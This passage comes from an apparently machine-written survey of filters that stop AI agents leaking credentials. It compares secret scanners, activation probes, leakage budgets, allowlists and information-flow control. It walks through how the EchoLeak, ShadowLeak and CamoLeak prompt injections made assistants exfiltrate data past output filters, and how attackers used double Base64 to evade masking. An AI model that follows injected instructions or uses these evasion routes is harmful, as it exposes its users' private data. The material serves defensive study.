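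GitHub's scanner had the highest precision in the 2023 study by Basak and colleagues, at 75%, but missed almost two-thirds of the secrets. They credited the open-source scanner Gitleaks with 3,901 different secrets and GitHub with 1,606, though GitHub denied finding fewer secrets than open-source scanners when it quoted the 75% figure in its publicity. GitHub's count may be too high, because its scanner raised only 1,292 correct alerts. Basak and colleagues counted two strings as a match if they were similar enough, so a single alert may have received credit for several secrets.

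Several scanners missed some credentials because they had no rule for certain types of key. GitGuardian's scanner skipped HTML files to avoid false alarms, although the benchmark contained 1,337 credentials in such files. False alarms often came from rules that were too general. One rule treated any name ending in "key" or "token" as a credential, and an entropy test scored "ThisIsAReallyLongString" about as high as a string of random letters and digits.

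The high recall figures partly reflect how the researchers collected their test cases. Both teams used benchmarks built by using 761 regular expressions to find possible credentials, then labelling each one as real or harmless. The benchmarks therefore left out any credential that matched none of the patterns, which is why the patterns alone score 100% recall in Rahman and colleagues' results.

*Secrets That Survive Everything* (Gorijala, 2026) collected credentials differently and found much lower recall. With permission, Gorijala examined about 2,000 web applications at one organisation and found that 113 of them sent live credentials to visitors' browsers. A language model and manual review identified 194 credentials, and Gorijala then tested nine scanners on them. The best scanner that only reads code found 37%, and the best overall, Gorijala's own, found 78%. There were 27 credentials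 that no scanner found.

The organisation had already scanned its code before release, so earlier checks had missed these credentials. An operator who puts a second filter behind a first can expect the same difficulty, because the second receives mostly the cases that the first could not detect.

Some of the applications also contained encrypted settings, with the decryption key stored in the same place. Scanners that only read code could not find the credentials in these settings, but a tool that examined the settings after decryption could. The encryption, like the Base64 encoding of e-mail attachments, may not have been meant to evade a filter.

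People are not reliable at finding credentials either. Rahman and colleagues told 50 participants to check issue reports for secrets before submitting them, and 66% still submitted at least one secret they had overlooked. A filter that misses one accidental leak in ten can still help people who overlook secrets this often.

### Credentials followed by an unexpected character

Whether a scanner detects a credential can depend on the surrounding text. In *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, Mishra (2026) generated credentials from scanners' own rules and placed them in different contexts, such as a quoted setting or a program instruction. Mishra's own scanner detected at least 99.8% of them in each of ten contexts, but only 52% when the credential ended in a hyphen.

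The fault lay in the word boundary, a common feature of regular expressions that marks where a letter, digit or underscore meets any other kind of character. Programmers use it to match a key as a whole word. If a key ends in a hyphen and a quotation mark follows, there is no boundary between them, because neither is a letter, digit or underscore, and the rule can fail. The last character of one common type of token is equally likely to be any of 64, so this would happen in about one in 64 of those tokens.

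Gitleaks had a different fault: it accepts only certain characters after a credential. For six of the nine types it could detect, it missed the credential completely when some other character followed. TruffleHog had neither fault, but it covered the fewest types. Mishra found no statistically significant difference in recall between the three tools, because there were only ten types of credential to compare.

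These faults matter for accidental leaks because an agent's language model may put a key in a sentence, a table, a link or a block of code. An operator can test each rule by sending a made-up key through the filter in each of these settings, and should repeat the tests after any repair. Mishra's first fix for the hyphen problem looked correct but stopped two rules from detecting credentials they had previously caught.

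### Accidental leaks by coding agents and add-ons

SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* reports GitGuardian's finding that 3.2% of public uploads co-written with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of uploads overall. The agent may not be the cause, since people who use it may build more software that depends on API keys, and a person could have added the secret. But GitGuardian's scanner recognised all of these secrets, so a similar scanner could have stopped them before the upload.

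Agents can also leak credentials while they work. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17,022 "skills", packages of instructions and code that people install to give an agent a new ability. It found leaks in 520 skills (3.1%). Of these, 83 were malicious and the other 437 leaked through carelessness.

Debugging messages accounted for 1,007 of the 1,371 faults in the careless skills. Programmers often make a program print its settings to see what went wrong, and the settings may include a password. The password appears on the screen when a person runs the program, but when an agent runs it, the scaffolding usually passes the printed text to the model, which may later repeat the password to someone else.

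A filter on tool responses can remove the password before the model reads it. This is better than filtering the final reply, because the model has had no chance to rewrite the password.

*Agents in the Wild* (2026) scanned posts and comments on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found 572 matches for API-key patterns from 101 agents. The count does not distinguish working keys from examples or made-up ones. A filter using the same patterns would have blocked all 572 before publication, including any that were harmless.

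### How GitHub masks build logs

GitHub also runs automated jobs for programmers, such as testing a program after every change. Each job logs its output, and on a public project anyone may be able to read the log. Jobs often need passwords or keys, so programmers store these with GitHub, which supplies them to the job and masks them in the log.

Older GitHub documentation describes a search for the exact value of each stored secret and for common encodings of it, such as Base64. It warns that this "redaction is not guaranteed", because a program can transform a secret in many ways. GitHub's current guide, *Secure use*, also says that masking is not guaranteed and relies largely on exact matches. It does not mention the search for common encodings, and it tells programmers to register any Base64 or percent-encoded form themselves. The change in wording does not prove that the software changed,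 but programmers would be unwise to count on automatic masking of encoded secrets.

Masking also depends on how a programmer stores the secret. Suppose Mara Lindqvist's software supplier stores her whole customer record as a single secret. If a job prints only her API key, an exact search for the whole record misses the key. GitHub therefore advises programmers to store each sensitive value separately. GitHub can also mask some unregistered values by their format, including database connection strings and several kinds of access token, according to its *Secrets reference*.

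GitHub's *Compromised runners*, a guide to attacks on the machines that run these jobs, says masking helps against accidental disclosure but is "not a true security boundary". Malicious code in a job can alter a secret before printing it, or bypass the log by sending the secret directly to an outside server.

### The tj-actions attack

In March 2025, attackers used a disguise of this kind against tj-actions/changed-files, a component that tells an automated job which files have changed. More than 23,000 projects used the component, according to the official advisory reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-MRRH-FWG8-R2C3* (2025). The attackers changed its existing version labels to point to malicious code, so projects set to use a previously safe version could receive the attackers' code instead.

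On 14 and 15 March, that code searched the memory of the program running each job for secrets and printed any it found to the job's log. Anyone could read the secrets on public projects with public logs. The advisory does not say how many of the 23,000 projects exposed secrets.

The code encoded the secrets in Base64 twice. heise's *Attack via GitHub action tool spied out secrets* explains that this was meant to stop security tools from recognising and filtering the data. That would make sense if the attackers expected GitHub to recognise a single layer, as its older documentation said it did. Real attackers therefore use double Base64 encoding, which several agent filters would miss, given their documented limits.

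A filter that decoded two layers of encoding could have found the secrets if it had their values or formats to match against. Attackers could respond with a third layer or a private encoding, but the incident suggests that ordinary attackers may use only as much disguise as they think they need. Decoding a few layers would at least make them do more work.

The security company StepSecurity discovered the attack because a job made an unexpected connection to an outside address, where the malicious code was fetching a second program. The stolen secrets left through the log, a channel that the projects had approved and in many cases made public. Restricting network connections could have stopped this attack by blocking the download, but malicious code that needed no download could still have printed secrets in the log.

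The advisory told affected projects to cancel and replace any exposed credentials.

### Base64 detection in GitHub's scanner

In November 2025, GitHub announced that its secret scanner could now detect a simpler version of this disguise. *Secret scanning detects Base64-encoded secrets and more* (2025) lists 21 types of secret that the scanner can detect in Base64, including keys from AWS, Anthropic and Google. Push protection blocks these encoded forms by default.

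The improvement applies to code stored on GitHub, while tj-actions printed its secrets in build logs. GitHub uses separate tools for the two, so the new feature would not have masked the secrets in those logs even if it decoded both layers. The announcement does not specify how many layers the feature can decode. It also leaves out many types of secret that the scanner can recognise in their ordinary form, such as OpenAI's API keys, though GitHub said it would continue to add more.

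Base64 detection also helps catch accidental leaks. Chen and colleagues found a skill whose developer had written a password-like credential into the code in Base64. Anyone who installed the skill could decode it, but a scanner that looked only for the original characters would have missed it.

### EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and CamoLeak

In 2025, security researchers disclosed three leaks from widely used AI assistants. In each demonstration, a prompt injection made the assistant send out private data that its user was allowed to read.

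| Case and product | Data at risk | Route out | Output checks | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Information from the user's Microsoft 365 services | The web address of an image that loaded automatically | Removal of links and images; a list of sites from which images could load | Microsoft patched the flaw |
| ShadowLeak, ChatGPT's Deep Research | Data from a Gmail inbox | A web address that the agent requested | Guardrails that flagged direct attempts, according to a news summary | OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025 |
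| CamoLeak, GitHub Copilot Chat | Private code, AWS keys and details of undisclosed bugs | Images loaded through GitHub's own relay | A list of sites from which images could load | GitHub disabled images in the chat and blocked this use of the relay |

Loading an image, like fetching a page, sends a server the address and any data in it. Browsers load images automatically, so the user does not have to click anything.

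**EchoLeak.** *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of the attack, lists several defences Microsoft had in place: a filter for prompt injections, a filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and a content security policy. The policy lists the sites from which the browser may load images and other material, so it works as a kind of destination allowlist.

The attack got past all three. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the researchers, from Aim Labs, wrote links and images in a less common notation that the output filters did not remove. China's national firewall similarly missed forbidden site names in their standard encoding. The researchers then sent the data through a Microsoft domain that the policy allowed. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that, according to Microsoft, nobody had exploited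 the flaw in a real attack.

Deep Research is a ChatGPT agent that searches the web and can read a user's e-mail if the user connects an account. *ShadowLeak*, by Radware, the security company that found the flaw, describes how instructions hidden in one e-mail made the agent send inbox data to an outside address. The agent sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so a company that scanned all traffic leaving its own network would not have seen the data.

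Radware's attack also appears to have needed to encode the data. *OpenAI Patches 'ShadowLeak' Flaw*, a short summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, says that Base64 helped the data pass guardrails that had flagged direct attempts. This evidence is second-hand and does not establish whether the guardrail was a string filter, a classifier or the model's own training.

According to SecurityWeek, the hidden instructions also included one to try again if the agent failed. An attacker who can plant only one message may therefore get more than one attempt, even if the agent reads it only once.

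Legit Security, which discovered the flaw, reports in *CamoLeak* that an attacker could extract secrets and source code from private projects through GitHub Copilot Chat, which answers questions about code. GitHub loads outside images through a relay called Camo, and its content security policy allowed images from the relay. Petri's *GitHub Copilot Chat Hit by ‘CamoLeak’ Flaw Allowing Silent Data Exfiltration* describes how the attacker prepared a set of image addresses, each standing for one character, and Copilot loaded them in an order that spelled out the data.

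None of those requests contained an AWS key or a recognisable piece of one. To detect the leak, a filter would have had to examine the requests in sequence and match each address to the character it represented. A limit on the number of images, like the capacity limits described earlier, would have reduced how much data could leak.

### What vendors changed

GitHub responded to CamoLeak by turning off images in Copilot Chat on 14 August 2025. This closed the route the data had taken, and a new encoding would not reopen it. Users lost a feature, but most questions about code don't require images.

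GitHub had made a similar choice after an earlier leak from Copilot Chat in a code editor. Willison's *GitHub Copilot Chat* describes a fix that stopped the program from loading images from untrusted sites, which restricts where data can go without requiring a list of forbidden strings. CamoLeak later showed how such a restriction can fail when an approved service fetches material from elsewhere or leaves a record that an attacker can read.

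It is less clear what Microsoft and OpenAI changed after EchoLeak and ShadowLeak. The two GitHub fixes are too few to show how vendors generally respond, but the reason for them applies widely. In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*, Willison (2025) calls the attack a variant of leaks already seen in a dozen products. An assistant is at risk whenever it can read private data, encounters text from strangers and can send data out. Removing its ability to send data out prevents the leak even if the prompt injection succeeds.

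Turning off images does much less to prevent accidental leaks. If Lindqvist's supplier lets an agent e-mail customers, the agent can still paste her record into a message to the wrong customer. A credential filter could catch her API key in that message, so the filter is useful even after the operator has closed the routes that an attacker would prefer.

### Missing successes and unnoticed leaks

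Public incidents give a distorted picture of how often filters fail, because failures are more likely to be reported than successes. Researchers who bypass Microsoft's defences can publish the finding, and may receive a reward or attract customers. An operator whose filter blocks a key in an outgoing e-mail has little reason to announce it, and may not want to reveal that an agent tried to send the key.

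Suppose a filter stops 9,900 of 10,000 accidental leaks in a year, and a researcher demonstrates one way to get past it. If news reports cover only the demonstration, readers who rely on them will learn that an attacker could defeat the filter, but not that it stopped 9,900 accidental leaks.

GitHub has some of the missing data. *Enhanced push protection features for developers and organizations* describes a page that shows each organisation how many secrets the filter blocked and how many its programmers uploaded anyway. GitHub's published totals are useful for the same reason, although GitHub sells security products and so has a motive to publicise what they stop.

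Other leaks are never counted, because a thief who obtains an API key has no reason to report it and a filter cannot log a match it missed. This gap is larger for personal facts than for credentials. If an agent tells a contractor that the owner of a Leeds bakery has been behind on her payments since her divorce, no key stops working, no scanner finds the sentence later, and the owner might never learn of it.

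An operator can measure part of what the incident record leaves out by planting made-up credentials and customer records in an agent's test tasks, then checking every output channel for them. Because the operator knows what each record contains, a reviewer can also look for paraphrases that the filter missed. The test can estimate the filter's recall for accidental leaks in that agent's own work, but not how often an attacker would succeed, because an attacker can choose a disguise that the test did not include.

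## Tests of string filters beside other controls

String filters miss some leaks, so an operator has to decide which other controls to add. Researchers have tested monitors that examine the model's internals, fake secrets planted as traps, limits on how much an agent reveals over time, and rules about where data may go. Only a few studies tested a text check and another control on the same leaks, so the rest of the comparison must combine results from different tests.

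### Reading the model's internal state

A language model computes each token by passing long lists of numbers, called activations, through many layers. The activations depend on what the model is doing, so a program that reads them may detect that the model is encoding something even if the finished text looks harmless. In *MIRAGE*, Revankar, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) built such a monitor by training a simple classifier, called a probe, on activations from models that were either just answering a question or also encoding a string in the answer.

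They report most results as an AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case. Suppose two attacks score 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless cases score 0.5 and 0.1. The attack scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1. An operator cannot predict the number of false alarms from the AUC alone, because that number depends on the score at which the monitor raises an alarm.

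To see how the probe handled unfamiliar encodings, the researchers trained it on eight types and tested it on a ninth, repeating this for every type. The average AUC was between 0.975 and 1.000 in all eight models. For letter shifts, hexadecimal and rearranged letters, it was at least 0.998 in every model. In Mistral-7B alone, the probe did worse when the model hid a message in its choice of words, with an AUC of 0.89 for synonyms, 0.87 for acrostics and 0.76 for a message retold as a story.

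The paper's headline comparison is an AUC of 0.918 for the monitor, on 126 agent scenarios, against 0.518 for "output-only detection". The second figure comes from a perplexity test, not a string filter, on a separate set of encoded replies. Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model.

Other text checks did much better. On one set of replies, measuring the share of digits gave an AUC of 0.874, against 0.969 for the probe. A trained text classifier averaged 0.846 on unfamiliar encodings but only 0.295 on homophone substitution, where it usually ranked harmless replies as more suspicious than encoded ones. Regular expressions found none of the messages that the model hid in the position of letters, while the probe found 90–100% of them. The probe therefore has a large advantage on encodings that look like ordinary text, but only a modest one on the rest.

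In the 126 scenarios, a small model, Qwen-7B, had tools for tasks such as sending e-mail, and its instructions contained credentials. The model refused 27 of the 81 attacks. The probe caught 31 of the other 54 as the model wrote. According to the paper, it missed the remaining 23 mainly because the model used a tool to do the encoding. A second reading, taken just before the model began to write, caught 19 of those 23, at a setting that wrongly flagged about 10% of harmless requests. Together the two readings caught 50 of the 54 attacks that the model did not refuse.

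The probe raised no false alarms on 1,489 ordinary replies. On 46 harmless tasks that involved encoding, such as explaining how Base64 works, it wrongly flagged 0% of them with Qwen-7B, 18.8% with Mistral-7B and 100% with Phi-3.5. Adjusting the threshold with 200 harmless examples brought Mistral's rate below 5%.

The researchers also made 120 attempts to get an encoded secret past the probe, and none succeeded. But the model encoded the secret correctly in only six of them, so this is weak evidence that the probe is hard to evade. At a higher alarm threshold, three of the six got through. In all three, the researchers had asked for percent-encoding, which left the key unchanged because none of its characters needed encoding. A string filter with the key on its list would therefore have caught them.

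The probe is meant to detect encoding, and copying a key involves none. For the same reason, it would probably do little to stop an agent that pastes the record of Mara Lindqvist, the bakery owner in the earlier examples, into an e-mail. It also needs access to the model's activations, which most operators who rent a model through an API don't have.

### Planted secrets and a leakage budget

In *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, Chauhan and Revankar (2026), two of the same researchers, ran a similar probe and a substring search on the same credential attacks. The substring search had an AUC of 0.73 and wrongly flagged 8% of harmless prompts, compared with 0.998 and 1.5% for the probe. A search for a long random key should almost never match harmless text, so the 8% suggests that the search used shorter or more general strings.

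The paper also compares the probe with text checks on ten disguises that were not in the probe's training data, including Base64, look-alike letters, reversed text and paraphrase. The text checks did worse on several of these, while the probe's results stayed about the same. The paper shows this only in a chart, without exact values.

As a second control, the researchers planted fake credentials where the model could see them and searched its replies for them. They generated the fakes from a statistical model of which characters tend to follow one another in real credentials, so that an attacker could not easily tell them apart. An attacker who picks one credential at random from *m* real ones and *k* fakes has a *k* / (*m* + *k*) chance of picking a fake. With one real key, three fakes and a search that finds 99% of leaked fakes, the operator would detect about 74% of such thefts. If the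 instructions reveal which key works, for example by saying it is for payments, the attacker can avoid the fakes.

Searching for planted fake secrets caught 30% of single-message attacks and raised no false alarms. Because this is a string search, an encoded fake can get past it, as an encoded real key can. A service could also raise an alarm when someone tries to use a fake key, however the key got out, but the study did not test this.

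The third control was a budget for slow leaks. If an attacker extracts Lindqvist's API key one character at a time, no single reply contains anything a filter would recognise. A trained network compares each reply with the real secret and 16 decoys, and divides its confidence among the 17. If the real secret receives a share *s*, the reply scores log<sub>2</sub>(17*s*) bits. A reply that gives no clue leaves that share at 1/17 and scores 0. A hint that doubles the share scores 1 bit, and complete confidence in the real secret scores about 4.09 bits. The monitor adds up the scores and blocks the reply that uses up the budget.

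The researchers tested this on 50 invented conversations of 20 turns each, in which four to eight turns leaked something. With a budget of 10 bits, the monitor detected 90% of the leaks without blocking any harmless conversations. The substring search detected none, the search for planted secrets detected 6%, and Llama Guard, a model that judges each reply separately, detected 12%. A string filter that joined recent replies together before searching might have done better, but the study did not test one.

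The budget missed some conversations that leaked early and ended before the total reached the limit. It also can't catch a whole key leaked in one reply, because such a reply scores at most 4.09 bits, so it needs a string filter beside it. Unlike the capacity limits described earlier, it offers no guarantee, because the network may fail to recognise a hint and score it too low. An attacker can also reset the total by starting a new conversation, unless the operator keeps a record across sessions.

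The complete system detected 94% of single-message attacks, with false alarms on 1.8% of harmless prompts and a delay of 16 milliseconds. Without the probe, which an operator using a rented model could not run, it detected 71%. The system did not check the arguments of tool calls, through which data left in the *Silent Egress* test.

### Removing hidden data from permitted messages

A message that contains no known secret and goes to an approved address can still carry hidden data. The monitor in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* is designed to remove such data without recognising it. It standardises features that a sender can vary without a reader noticing, such as invisible characters, spacing, the order of data fields and the choice between synonyms. It also alters images and sound, and can control when messages leave.

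The paper measures how much the receiver can still recover, beyond guessing, after the monitor has acted. In its default mode, the monitor removed five of nine kinds of hidden text completely. The other four (spacing, punctuation, synonyms and Base64) arrived intact, although the monitor flagged every one. With all its rules switched on, the monitor removed all nine completely. Metere, the paper's author, wrote both the monitor and the programs that hid the data, so the result may not hold for methods that Metere did not think of.

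The default mode is weaker because the stricter rules can damage ordinary messages. Standardising spaces can spoil a table or a block of code, and a rule against Base64 can stop a legitimate attachment. The paper gives no rate for this damage. Sending messages at fixed intervals hides any signal in their timing but makes users wait. A language model can optionally rephrase every message, but this costs money and gives an attacker another model to manipulate. The monitor also alters every image unless an approved program has signed it. The changes are too small to see, but each image can still carry up to 3 bits in its overall brightness.

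All this rewriting is meant to preserve a message's meaning for its reader, so it does not stop an agent from stating a private fact in plain English.

### Destination allowlists

A destination allowlist checks where a message is going and ignores its content. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a design for running agents on company servers. The design blocks every outgoing connection except those to a few named hosts, typically an internal gateway and the service that runs the model. If an attacker's server is not on the list, the agent cannot send data there directly, however the data is encoded.

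*Environment Steering* (2026), a paper on controlling agents' data flows, argues that a rule restricting where an agent can send data is sufficient against theft when the user's request names the destination. It calls scanning messages fragile because a scan can block a legitimate message that contains the protected value. The argument does not cover accidental disclosure, because an agent can still send too much data to the right address.

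In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured how much work such restrictions prevented. They gave 12 coding agents 89 tasks, first without restrictions and then under a strict policy that allowed connections to only 205 domains and also limited file access and administrator rights. The allowlist alone made only one task impossible. When other tasks needed something from an unlisted site, a listed site had an equivalent.

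On the 82 tasks that remained possible, the average success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1% under the full policy. Removing administrator rights alone lowered it to 66.9%, so the allowlist and the remaining limits together lowered it by less than two further points. Agents often kept trying after a refusal, and runs with a network block had 10.5 blocked requests on average. The full policy raised costs by 16% to 167%, depending on the agent. The study did not test how many leaks the policy would stop.

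The main gap in a list of approved hosts is a site that accepts uploads from anyone, because the list allows data to go to an attacker's account there as well as the operator's. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for healthcare, lets some agents connect to GitHub and others to Slack and Telegram. An attacker can open an account on such a service and have the agent send data to it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) makes the same point about messaging platforms, whose servers connect an agent to both harmless and malicious people.

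Finer rules can narrow this gap. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training AI agents, describes a proxy that checks the path and type of each request as well as the host. An operator could use such rules to allow downloads from a site but refuse uploads, though the address of a permitted download can still contain data. An approved site can also redirect a request to a site that is not approved. The design in *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) follows a redirect only if the new address is also on the list.

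### Information-flow control

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and checks them before the data leaves. Suppose the supplier's staff and Lindqvist may read her customer record, and the staff and a contractor may read a repair schedule. Only the staff may read both, so anything the agent writes from the two documents gets a label that lists only the staff. If the agent tries to send the contractor a summary of both, the system blocks it regardless of wording, because the label depends on which documents the agent used.

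*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that works this way. A second label in FIDES records whether data came from a trusted source. A web page could contain a prompt injection, so after a model reads a page, the system may have to forbid sensitive actions for the rest of the task. FIDES postpones that restriction by storing the page under a variable name, which the main model can pass along without seeing the text. A separate model with no tools can read the page and answer questions about it. If the operator limits the answer to yes or no, at most one bit of information from the page reaches the main model.

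The researchers tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks with planted prompt injections. An ordinary agent carried out 152 of the injected instructions. With label checks switched on, neither the ordinary agent nor FIDES carried out any. The checks also stopped a lot of legitimate work, as the share of tasks completed without any attack shows:

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
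|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES with checks | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

FIDES completed about 50% of tasks on average across the four areas, compared with 84% for the ordinary agent without checks. Some of the loss came from GPT-4o's mistakes in handling variables. FIDES completed 41% of the travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with o1, a stronger model at the time, so the loss may be smaller with current models.

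The perfect security score partly reflects how the researchers labelled the data. They marked a type of data as untrusted if the benchmark placed an attack in it, but an operator would not know which types contain attacks. Confidentiality labels can be wrong too. FIDES uses an e-mail's sender and recipients to infer who may read it, although someone may have shared it more widely.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates planning from reading more strictly. *CapLite* (2026), a paper on a related defence, lists CaMeL's parts as a privileged model, a quarantined model, an interpreter and a set of security policies. The privileged model turns the user's request into a program, the quarantined model handles untrusted text, and the interpreter runs the program and enforces the policies. The privileged model has to write the program before it receives any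 tool's output. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that someone must therefore document the format of every tool's results in advance.

In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), newly generated injection attacks succeeded in 17.5% of cases without a defence and 2.5% with CaMeL, but the agent completed only 27.5% of its tasks with CaMeL. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to remove injected instructions from what an agent reads, allowed 7.5% of attacks and completed 90% of tasks. These percentages are all multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 cases, so CaMeL and PromptArmor may differ by only two successful attacks. An agent with CaMeL also needs 2.8 times as many tokens as an unprotected one, according to figures that Davidovich and colleagues cite.

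Both systems perform poorly when a user asks an agent to follow instructions in a document, because the document could contain an attack. FIDES failed many banking tasks for this reason. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against prompt injection and found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user let the content the agent read determine its actions.

### How the controls compare

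The table gives measured results and marks everything else as unknown. "Known encodings" are common ones such as Base64, and "unknown encodings" are those the control was not built or trained to recognise. The figures come from different tests, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Control | Accidental leaks | Known encodings | Unknown encodings | Paraphrase | False alarms or lost work | Running cost |
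|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denylist | Three common scanners found 36–94% of credentials | Unknown | Regular expressions found 0% of messages hidden in letter positions | Missed the reworded leaks in *AgentLeak* | 0.2% of harmless segments in *AgentLeak*; 8% of prompts in the credential study | About 2 ms for a text search |
| Internal-state probe | Unknown | AUC 0.93–0.97 in three models; 0.64 in a fourth, which refused most attacks | AUC 0.975–1.000 | AUC 0.76–1.00 for messages retold as stories | 0–100% of harmless encoding tasks, depending on the model | About 1 ms |
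| Planted fake secrets | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 0% | About 2 ms |
| Leakage budget | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None in 50 conversations | 14 ms together with planted secrets |
| Egress monitor, all rules on | Unknown | Removed all nine kinds of hidden text | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Destination allowlist | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Made 1 of 89 coding tasks impossible | Unknown on its own |
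| Information-flow control | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | FIDES completed about 34 percentage points fewer tasks | CaMeL used 2.8 times as many tokens |

Some of the unknown results are easy to predict from how a control works. An allowlist blocks messages to unlisted servers, and information-flow control blocks messages to recipients who are not allowed to read the data. Both do this whether the data is encoded, paraphrased or in plain text.

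There is less evidence about accidental leaks. An allowlist stops one only if the agent picks an unapproved address, and none of these studies counted how often that happens. Information-flow control could stop more accidental leaks because it can treat two approved recipients differently, but the tests of FIDES and CaMeL measured protection against injected instructions, not against mistakes.

A denylist and a destination allowlist fail in different situations, which is a good reason to use both. The allowlist blocks a disguised key on its way to an unlisted server, and the denylist can catch a plain key in an e-mail to an approved contractor. Neither stops the agent from mentioning Lindqvist's divorce to that contractor in its own words. Information-flow control could, but only if the operator had labelled the note about the divorce separately from the billing details the contractor is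 allowed to see.
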